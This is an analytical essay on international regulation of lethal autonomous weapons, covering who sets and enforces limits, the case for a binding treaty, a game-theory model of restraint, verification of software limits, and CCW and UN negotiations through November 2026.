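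Making an agreement voluntary does not by itself persuade reluctant states to join. They seem to join when it requires little of them, and even then a change of government can reverse that decision. The better argument for flexible rules is that they suit technical details. Congress could require every autonomous weapon to have a tested means of termination and let the Pentagon set, and regularly reduce, the number of seconds termination may take. Existing arrangements divide responsibility for rules less sensibly, because the people who must comply with a limit can often change it.

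| Limit | Who must comply | Who can change it | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company terms | Customers who accept them | The company, or both sides by agreement | The company, if it can see the use | The company may end its service |
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon staff and weapon programmes | The Pentagon's leaders, on their own initiative or the president's orders | Officials of the same department | Refusal of approval, or internal discipline |
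| US reporting laws on autonomous weapons | The Pentagon | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Congressional committees | Hearings or budget cuts, but no fixed penalty |
| EU AI Act | Developers and users of civilian systems, but not of exclusively military ones | The EU's legislature | National authorities and the European Commission | Fines |
| The 2023 declaration and the A Coruña text | Endorsing states, by choice | The endorsing states, any of which can withdraw | Nobody | Criticism |
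| White House accord | Six companies, by choice | The companies and the White House | An external auditor and a presidential appointee | Damage to reputation |

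## The argument for a binding treaty

Ministries and companies can rewrite most of their own limits on military AI without asking anyone else. But a government that joins a treaty accepts a duty under international law and cannot change the terms unless the other members agree, although it can usually leave after giving notice.

The case for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons rests on five premises:

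1. Some uses of force that armies delegate to machines risk grave harm that nobody can undo.
2. A state that holds back alone will come under pressure to give up its restraint as its rivals go ahead.
3. Existing law leaves gaps that matter.
4. Governments can write a rule precise enough to separate a breach from compliance.
5. They can check compliance well enough, or the treaty is worth having even if they can't.

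An opponent needs to defeat only one of them.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The ICRC worries most about autonomous weapons that attack people. It finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which such weapons would not carry a significant risk of breaking IHL, even when used against soldiers. The law protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and it forbids denying quarter, which means refusing to spare people who give themselves up. A munition might recognise enemy soldiers by their outlines and rifles. But a man who has decided to surrender may still be holding his rifle, and one with a broken leg may be lying in much the same position as a sniper. The munition could correctly classify both as enemy soldiers and kill them even though the law protects them.

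The Red Cross also expects these weapons to spread beyond armies. Police could use them, although human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort, and armed groups could acquire or modify them. Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'* quotes Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, who objects more fundamentally that no machine should ever have the power to decide whether a person lives. On that view, a low error rate would not make the weapons acceptable.

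But autonomous weapons might also spare civilians. In a paper that the Congressional Research Service (2022) quotes, the United States argued that automated targeting functions can let weapons hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that autonomous weapons have big advantages in this respect, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that a robot has no life of its own to protect. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may fire at a car that doesn't slow down, whereas a robot can wait.

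Much of that benefit comes from having nobody present. A remotely controlled robot can also wait, while a person still decides whether it fires. The claim about accuracy is stronger, since software may well aim better than an exhausted crew. However, good aim doesn't help a machine recognise a surrender, and no government is known to have published error rates that would let outsiders compare autonomous weapons with human crews in a town.

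Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign, wants to prohibit only those autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Accuracy and speed are good reasons to keep guns that shoot down missiles. The possible benefits to civilians are an argument against a total ban, but they do little to justify the particular weapons that worry the Red Cross.

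### Restraint under competition

In a 2024 resolution, the UN General Assembly warned that autonomous weapons could start an arms race and lower the threshold for conflict (Human Rights Watch, *Killer Robots*, 2024). A government may share this concern and still not want to limit its own autonomous weapons unless others do the same.

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each choose whether to restrain (keep a human decision in every attack) or to delegate attacks to machines. The figures are invented, and higher is better.

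| | B restrains | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3 for A, 3 for B | 0 for A, 4 for B |
| A delegates | 4 for A, 0 for B | 1 for A, 1 for B |

A does better by delegating, whatever B does. If B shows restraint, A gets 4 by delegating and 3 by showing restraint. If B delegates, A gets 1 by delegating and 0 by showing restraint. B faces the same choice, so both delegate and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had shown restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

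A treaty can change the result by making delegation risky. Suppose other states discover a breach with probability *p* and then impose a penalty worth *s*, for instance through sanctions. While B restrains, a breach is worth 4 − *ps* to A on average, so restraint pays if:

3 > 4 − *ps*, which means *ps* > 1

The condition is the same if B delegates, because A then compares 0 with 1 − *ps*. If the penalty is 4, restraint is the better choice for A as long as the chance of discovery exceeds 25 per cent. If the penalty is 1 or less, restraint is not the better choice even when discovery is certain.

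False accusations raise the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. If an innocent state has a 10 per cent chance of suffering the penalty of 4, it loses 0.4 on average, and the chance of catching a real breach must then exceed 35 per cent.

Rivals can also punish each other without outside help. Suppose A and B face this choice every year, with a 90 per cent chance that the rivalry continues for another year. It then lasts ten years on average, so lasting restraint is worth 30 to each of them. If A secretly breaks the treaty, it gets 4 a year until B finds out and 1 a year afterwards, when both delegate. With a 10 per cent chance of discovery each year, A can expect about 26 from cheating and would do better to keep the treaty. With a 5 per cent chance it can expect about 31, so cheating is slightly better. Fairly weak inspection may therefore be enough to deter cheating between long-term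 rivals, unless one of them expects to win before the other can retaliate.

The figure of 4 for a lone delegator is disputable, because armies have their own reasons to avoid weapons they can't control, which may attack their own troops. If a lone delegator got only 2, a state that trusted its rival to hold back would do better to hold back too, even without any penalty for delegating. The lower figure is probably right for weapons that often go wrong, but it becomes less accurate as they improve, and if the enemy keeps jamming an army's radio links, that army already has a strong reason to delegate. Even at the lower figure, a state that expects its rival to delegate will do the same, so each still needs some assurance that the other will hold back.

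Competition has recently led countries to give up limits on another weapon. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to leave the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which Russia had never joined. Their decision supports the claim that competition erodes restraint, but it is also a problem for supporters of a treaty, because these five countries were already in one.

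### What existing law leaves open

Russia told the September meeting that international humanitarian law applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. The United States has also argued that existing law is sufficient. Both are right that existing law covers autonomous weapons. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon to destroy a crowded market commits the same crime as if he had sent a bomber.

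Their objection is especially strong against parts of the Geneva text, because a ban on using weapons that cannot comply with IHL prohibits only what was already unlawful. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Turkey stated hours before the experts adopted their report that the passages containing the word "must" reflect existing obligations and create no new ones.

Agreeing that the law applies is easier than agreeing on what it requires. Lawyers still dispute whether an attacker must finish verifying a target before launch. In an article for the Lieber Institute, Sari argues that the duty to verify concerns the particular object under attack. He cites draft rules that the Red Cross wrote in 1958, which required a target to belong to a recognised military category and also to be "duly identified". If he is right, existing law is quite strict, but governments don't agree that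 he is.

The United States itself told the September meeting that the experts needed more time to spell out how existing rules apply to these weapons and when states should review modified ones. That is an admission that the law is unclear in places, but it doesn't show that only a treaty can clarify it. The American delegation suggested that states voluntarily exchange information about their practice. Austria feared that many different national interpretations would undermine the law. Voluntary exchanges would reveal these differences but wouldn't require any government to change its interpretation.

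A treaty could also give all its members the same duty to review whether new weapons would be lawful. States' current obligations differ. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires such reviews, but India, Israel, Turkey and the United States have not joined the protocol. The United States reviews its weapons anyway, as a matter of policy. Turkey accepted the Geneva passage on legal reviews only on the understanding that each state would follow its own obligations.

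Criminal responsibility is a harder problem. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it. If a commander follows the instructions for a munition and it attacks a bus the commander never meant to hit, a court may have nobody to convict, although the state remains responsible for any violation. Defenders of existing law can answer that the same is true when a guided bomb malfunctions. A treaty would help mainly if it assigned duties to particular people, such as requiring the commander to set a time limit, because a court can establish whether the commander set one.

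Even a binding version of the Geneva text would not cover some uses. Human Rights Watch reported that the final version narrows the scope from international law in general to international humanitarian law, which applies only in armed conflict. A gun that guards a border in peacetime falls mainly under human rights law.

Governments have added a specific rule to a general one before. IHL already prohibited weapons that cause superfluous injury, but states disagreed about whether that prohibition covered lasers designed to blind soldiers. A CCW protocol settled the question for its members in 1995.

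### Whether the rule can be precise

The December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law (IHL). It also prohibited any use in which people cannot anticipate and limit the weapon's effects as IHL requires. States would not be allowed to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot comply, except for the smallest number needed for training and for developing countermeasures. Human Rights Watch reported that the adopted text still restricts systems that cannot comply with the law.

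The Red Cross supports these bans but wants the two additions mentioned earlier, which depend less on prediction. Its proposed ban on weapons that target people would cover the development and use of any weapon that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. A target profile is the set of sensor readings that triggers an attack. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine that CCW members adopted in 1996. Earlier versions of the Geneva text contained the other addition, which would restrict targets to military objectives by nature, such as tanks.

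The proposals would treat some weapons very differently. The four weapons below are invented, and the entries are interpretations of each rule taken alone.

| Weapon | Ban on weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Ban on effects that people cannot anticipate and limit | Red Cross additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles | Permits | Permits | Permit |
| A munition that searches for military radars near an airport | Permits, since the munition could comply elsewhere | Forbids, if the user can't tell whether it will attack the airport's radar | Permit attacks on the military radars only |
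| A gun that fires at anyone who enters a closed military zone | Permits, if it could be used where only enemy fighters would enter | Forbids, if the user can't tell who will enter | Forbid |
| A munition that attacks a type of bus that has been carrying soldiers | Permits, since the munition could comply elsewhere | Forbids, if civilians may be using such buses again | Forbid |

The general bans leave almost everything to judgement. The ban on weapons that cannot comply with IHL would seldom rule one out, because nearly any weapon could comply somewhere, such as in an empty desert. Whether people can anticipate a weapon's effects depends on the place, the test results and how cautious the assessor is. The assessor usually works for the state that wants to use the weapon. The bans the Red Cross would add depend on what the weapon attacks, which an outsider has a better chance of establishing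 from a manual or wreckage.

The clearer rules would forbid some attacks that might be lawful and useful. A garrison under attack at night could lose soldiers while an operator approves each shot, even if there were no civilians within miles. The Red Cross would reply that some of the attackers may be wounded or trying to surrender. That is a good reply, but it is unlikely to persuade a commander who expects to be overrun.

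The Red Cross rules also have difficult borderline cases. A phone signal arguably represents the phone's owner, and a moving motorcycle nearly always has a rider. Negotiators would have to decide whether a munition that homes in on a phone signal or a motorcycle counts as targeting a person. The general bans would still be useful for cases that a list of targets misses, such as the munition near the airport, and the Red Cross wants both kinds of rule.

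Any treaty would also need to define the weapon. Earlier Geneva drafts required its components to be functionally integrated, but the adopted text requires only that they be "operating together". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari argues that the new wording may cover much looser networks. For example, an aircraft's sensor might find a target, a computer elsewhere might check it, and a missile battery might attack it, with different equipment doing each job the next day. States might then have to review the legality of equipment that isn't itself a weapon.

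The chair told delegates that the new phrase means the same as the old one, but Sari doubts it. A treaty could avoid part of the problem by prohibiting a kind of attack instead of a kind of equipment. If the treaty bars everyone from letting software choose a person as a target, it matters less which computer made the choice. Governments can therefore probably write a precise enough rule for weapons that target people, but a rule about unpredictable effects will stay vague unless they add figures for area, time or error.

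### Why software limits are hard to inspect

Arms inspectors have mostly examined large objects. Under New START, the treaty on nuclear arsenals that expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors could visit the other country's bases and check the number of warheads on a missile. Missiles take years to build, and satellites can photograph their silos.

Inspectors have much less to examine when a limit is in software. Two munitions may have the same airframe, sensors and warhead and differ only in a setting that makes one wait for approval. An army could secretly prepare a version of the software that doesn't wait and load it onto a thousand munitions in an afternoon, after the inspectors leave. Reading the program helps only if the inspectors know that the army will use the same program in war. If the program contains a learned model, inspectors can't tell from its weights what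 it will attack.

Governments also have a good reason to keep inspectors away from a munition's code, because it could reveal which false signals would defeat the weapon. Turkey stated in September that nobody should read the Geneva report as requiring states to share source code or training data.

### Partial checks

Inspection doesn't have to be perfect. In the payoff example, a 25 per cent chance of discovery was enough, and several partial methods together might provide it.

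In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed one method, in which armies keep records showing that a person ordered each attack. An army would keep each record secret but give an international body its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the record that an altered version would not match. In a later dispute, investigators could ask for the record and check it against the code. This would expose very little to an enemy and would make later tampering obvious. It couldn't show that the record was accurate when it was made, or that the army had recorded every attack. A two-second approval would also look much like a careful one, unless the record included the time the operator took.

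A government could also demonstrate a weapon to foreign visitors on a test range. A demonstration can show that a munition can stop on command or destroy itself, but not that it has no other mode, and the Geneva definition depends on what a weapon can do. Demonstrations are therefore more useful for confirming that a weapon has the features a treaty requires than for confirming that it lacks the abilities a treaty prohibits.

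An inquiry into a suspicious attack can use evidence that the attacking army doesn't control, such as wreckage, satellite images, recordings of radio signals and witnesses. If investigators found that jamming had blocked a munition's radio link from launch to impact, the army could hardly claim that an operator approved the target during the flight. The December draft requires each state to have effective internal ways of investigating incidents, but it doesn't provide for outside inquiries. After the gunship attack on the hospital in Kunduz, Médecins Sans Frontières asked for an investigation by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body. The commission needed the consent of the American and Afghan governments, and neither gave it. A treaty could require its members to consent to such investigations in advance.

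Hardware-based checks are meant to tie the software to something inspectors can examine. A security chip can block programs that lack an approved digital signature, or report the fingerprint of the running program. Phones already contain such chips. Inspectors could approve one version of the software and later check whether randomly chosen munitions still ran it. But the army owns the munition and could replace the chip or add a second computer. Hobbyists have defeated similar locks on game consoles with far fewer resources than a state has.

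A simple physical limit is harder to get around. If a munition's only battery lasts an hour, no software update will let it search for two, and an inspector can test the battery. No equivalent part prevents a munition from attacking people.

Suppose that logs, incident inquiries and hardware checks each had a 10 per cent chance of exposing a breach. If they worked independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 27 per cent, slightly more than the payoff example requires. This estimate is optimistic, because a government that decides to cheat will try to defeat all three together.

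### Two treaties without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits states from developing, making or keeping biological weapons, but it created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty, joined it, and then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised its suspicions within a year, but Moscow admitted nothing until President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

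In terms of the payoff example, the penalty for cheating was at least as weak as the means of detecting it. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may hold a veto. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would risk exposing commercial and defence secrets. Inspections of weapons software would face both objections.

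The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors either, yet states appear to have complied with it. It prohibits the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. China and the United States had both developed such weapons, and the United States had opposed a ban until that year. No army is known to have used such lasers on a large scale since.

Armies gave up little under the laser protocol. They could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and they had many other ways to stop a soldier. Many people also found deliberate blinding repugnant, and an army that blinded hundreds of soldiers could hardly have hidden it.

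A ban on autonomous weapons that target people might attract similar moral support, but armies would have to give up more. Drones cause a large share of the casualties in Ukraine, and jamming gives both sides a reason to let them find targets on their own. Violations would also be less visible, because a drone strike leaves the same wounds whether or not a person chose the target. As with biological research, much of the underlying work has civilian uses, and a state can do the rest in an ordinary office.

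Even so, a treaty with weak inspection could do some good. Military lawyers could reject a prohibited design, manufacturers could no longer advertise one openly, and governments that discovered a breach would have an agreed basis for sanctions. An army that can't openly buy a weapon or practise with it will also find it harder to use on a large scale. Such a treaty would not protect its members from a state determined to cheat, so they would still need defences against the weapons they had given up. The December draft allows for such defences through its exception for countermeasures.

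### The consensus text of September 2026

CCW members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2023 they asked their experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" but did not decide whether it would be binding, according to the United Nations (2025). The experts met formally for 30 days over the next three years.

Support for negotiations grew during that time. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). In its August briefing, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 supporting states, 66 of them CCW members. By the end of the final session, Human Rights Watch put the total at 76, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members.

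The group decides by consensus, so a majority can't impose a text. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch said Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text, for instance by removing its reference to ethical considerations. The American delegation was much happier with the result and praised the definition and the passages on human judgement. Turkey joined the consensus on 4 September but repeated that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

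The experts recommended that the CCW's Review Conference, a meeting held every five years, endorse the text in November and decide by consensus how to continue. At the preparatory meeting a week after the text's adoption, Austria, Panama and South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate. Panama proposed that any group that merely repeated the old discussions should meet for no more than five days. Switzerland also wanted binding rules but would accept an agreement that combined them with political commitments. France said the mandate could be for negotiations, though it was ready to work on any version that could win consensus.

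Other governments preferred more discussion. India wanted enough time for structured deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology. The United States favoured several years of work, with more sessions each year and subgroups for legal and technical questions. China asked for a mutually acceptable mandate. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion and thought taking the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive.

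### The October vote

In early October the United States proposed a five-year process to develop a non-binding instrument, while campaigners and the Red Cross wanted the work finished in one year, according to The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*. The campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a new CCW protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. In a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that without a negotiating mandate, the talks would keep stalling while armies deployed the weapons.

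On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The newspaper quotes the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, who considers China's ambiguity deliberate, since China favours a binding instrument only "when conditions have matured".

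The vote is not binding, but nearly as many countries were willing to ask for negotiations in 2026 as had supported the earlier resolution in December 2024, which the full Assembly approved by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The earlier resolution only arranged informal consultations, because the United States and a few other states opposed a mandate for negotiations.

### The Review Conference

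The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. According to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries backed binding rules within a fairly short time, but Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the plan.

Disputes over procedure took up much of the week. Excélsior had reported beforehand that Russia was trying to stop the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine at the conference. Russian objections forced the organisers to cancel several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia deliberately obstructed the talks, while the American delegates looked for wording everyone could accept. Antena 3's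 *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays the Guardian's report, adds that Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president after several states that are not CCW members were excluded from the talks.

That report is less clear about some other governments' positions. It lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the opponents of a binding law, but also describes European and NATO states as supporting or open to a new protocol. France's September statement fits the second description better. The report also counts China and Iran among the states open to a protocol, although both had abstained in October.

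On 21 November, delegates at UN talks agreed to "develop" an international pact on "killer robots". The conference president, Julien Thöni, said they used that word because some delegates had refused to accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of the advocacy group Lex International, described it as "pushing the can down the road", according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

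### What the experts must produce by 2028

Anews reported that the new mandate gives the experts two years to develop an instrument by consensus and recommend its legal status, including whether it should be a binding protocol. This goes further than the 2023 mandate, which asked only for the elements of an instrument. But the experts may recommend a non-binding text, and any CCW member can block any recommendation.

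If they did recommend a protocol, CCW members would also have to adopt it by consensus. Under the CCW's rules, a protocol takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it, and it binds only the states that accept it. Russia or the United States could therefore let a protocol pass without joining it. That option makes a protocol easier to adopt, but the protocol would do little to reassure a state whose main rival hasn't joined.

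Supporters could also negotiate outside the CCW, where a few states could not block a treaty. Governments agreed the 1997 mine treaty and the 2008 cluster munitions treaty this way. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could contain both of the Red Cross's additions and might begin with dozens of members. India, Russia and South Africa have warned against splitting the subject between forums. The major military powers would probably stay out, and the competition among them would continue. Russia and Ukraine never joined the cluster munitions treaty, and both have used cluster munitions in their war.

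A treaty can still influence governments outside it. The United States never joined the mine treaty, but it hardly used anti-personnel mines in the three decades after 1991. In 2024, however, it agreed to supply them to the Ukrainian army, which was losing ground.
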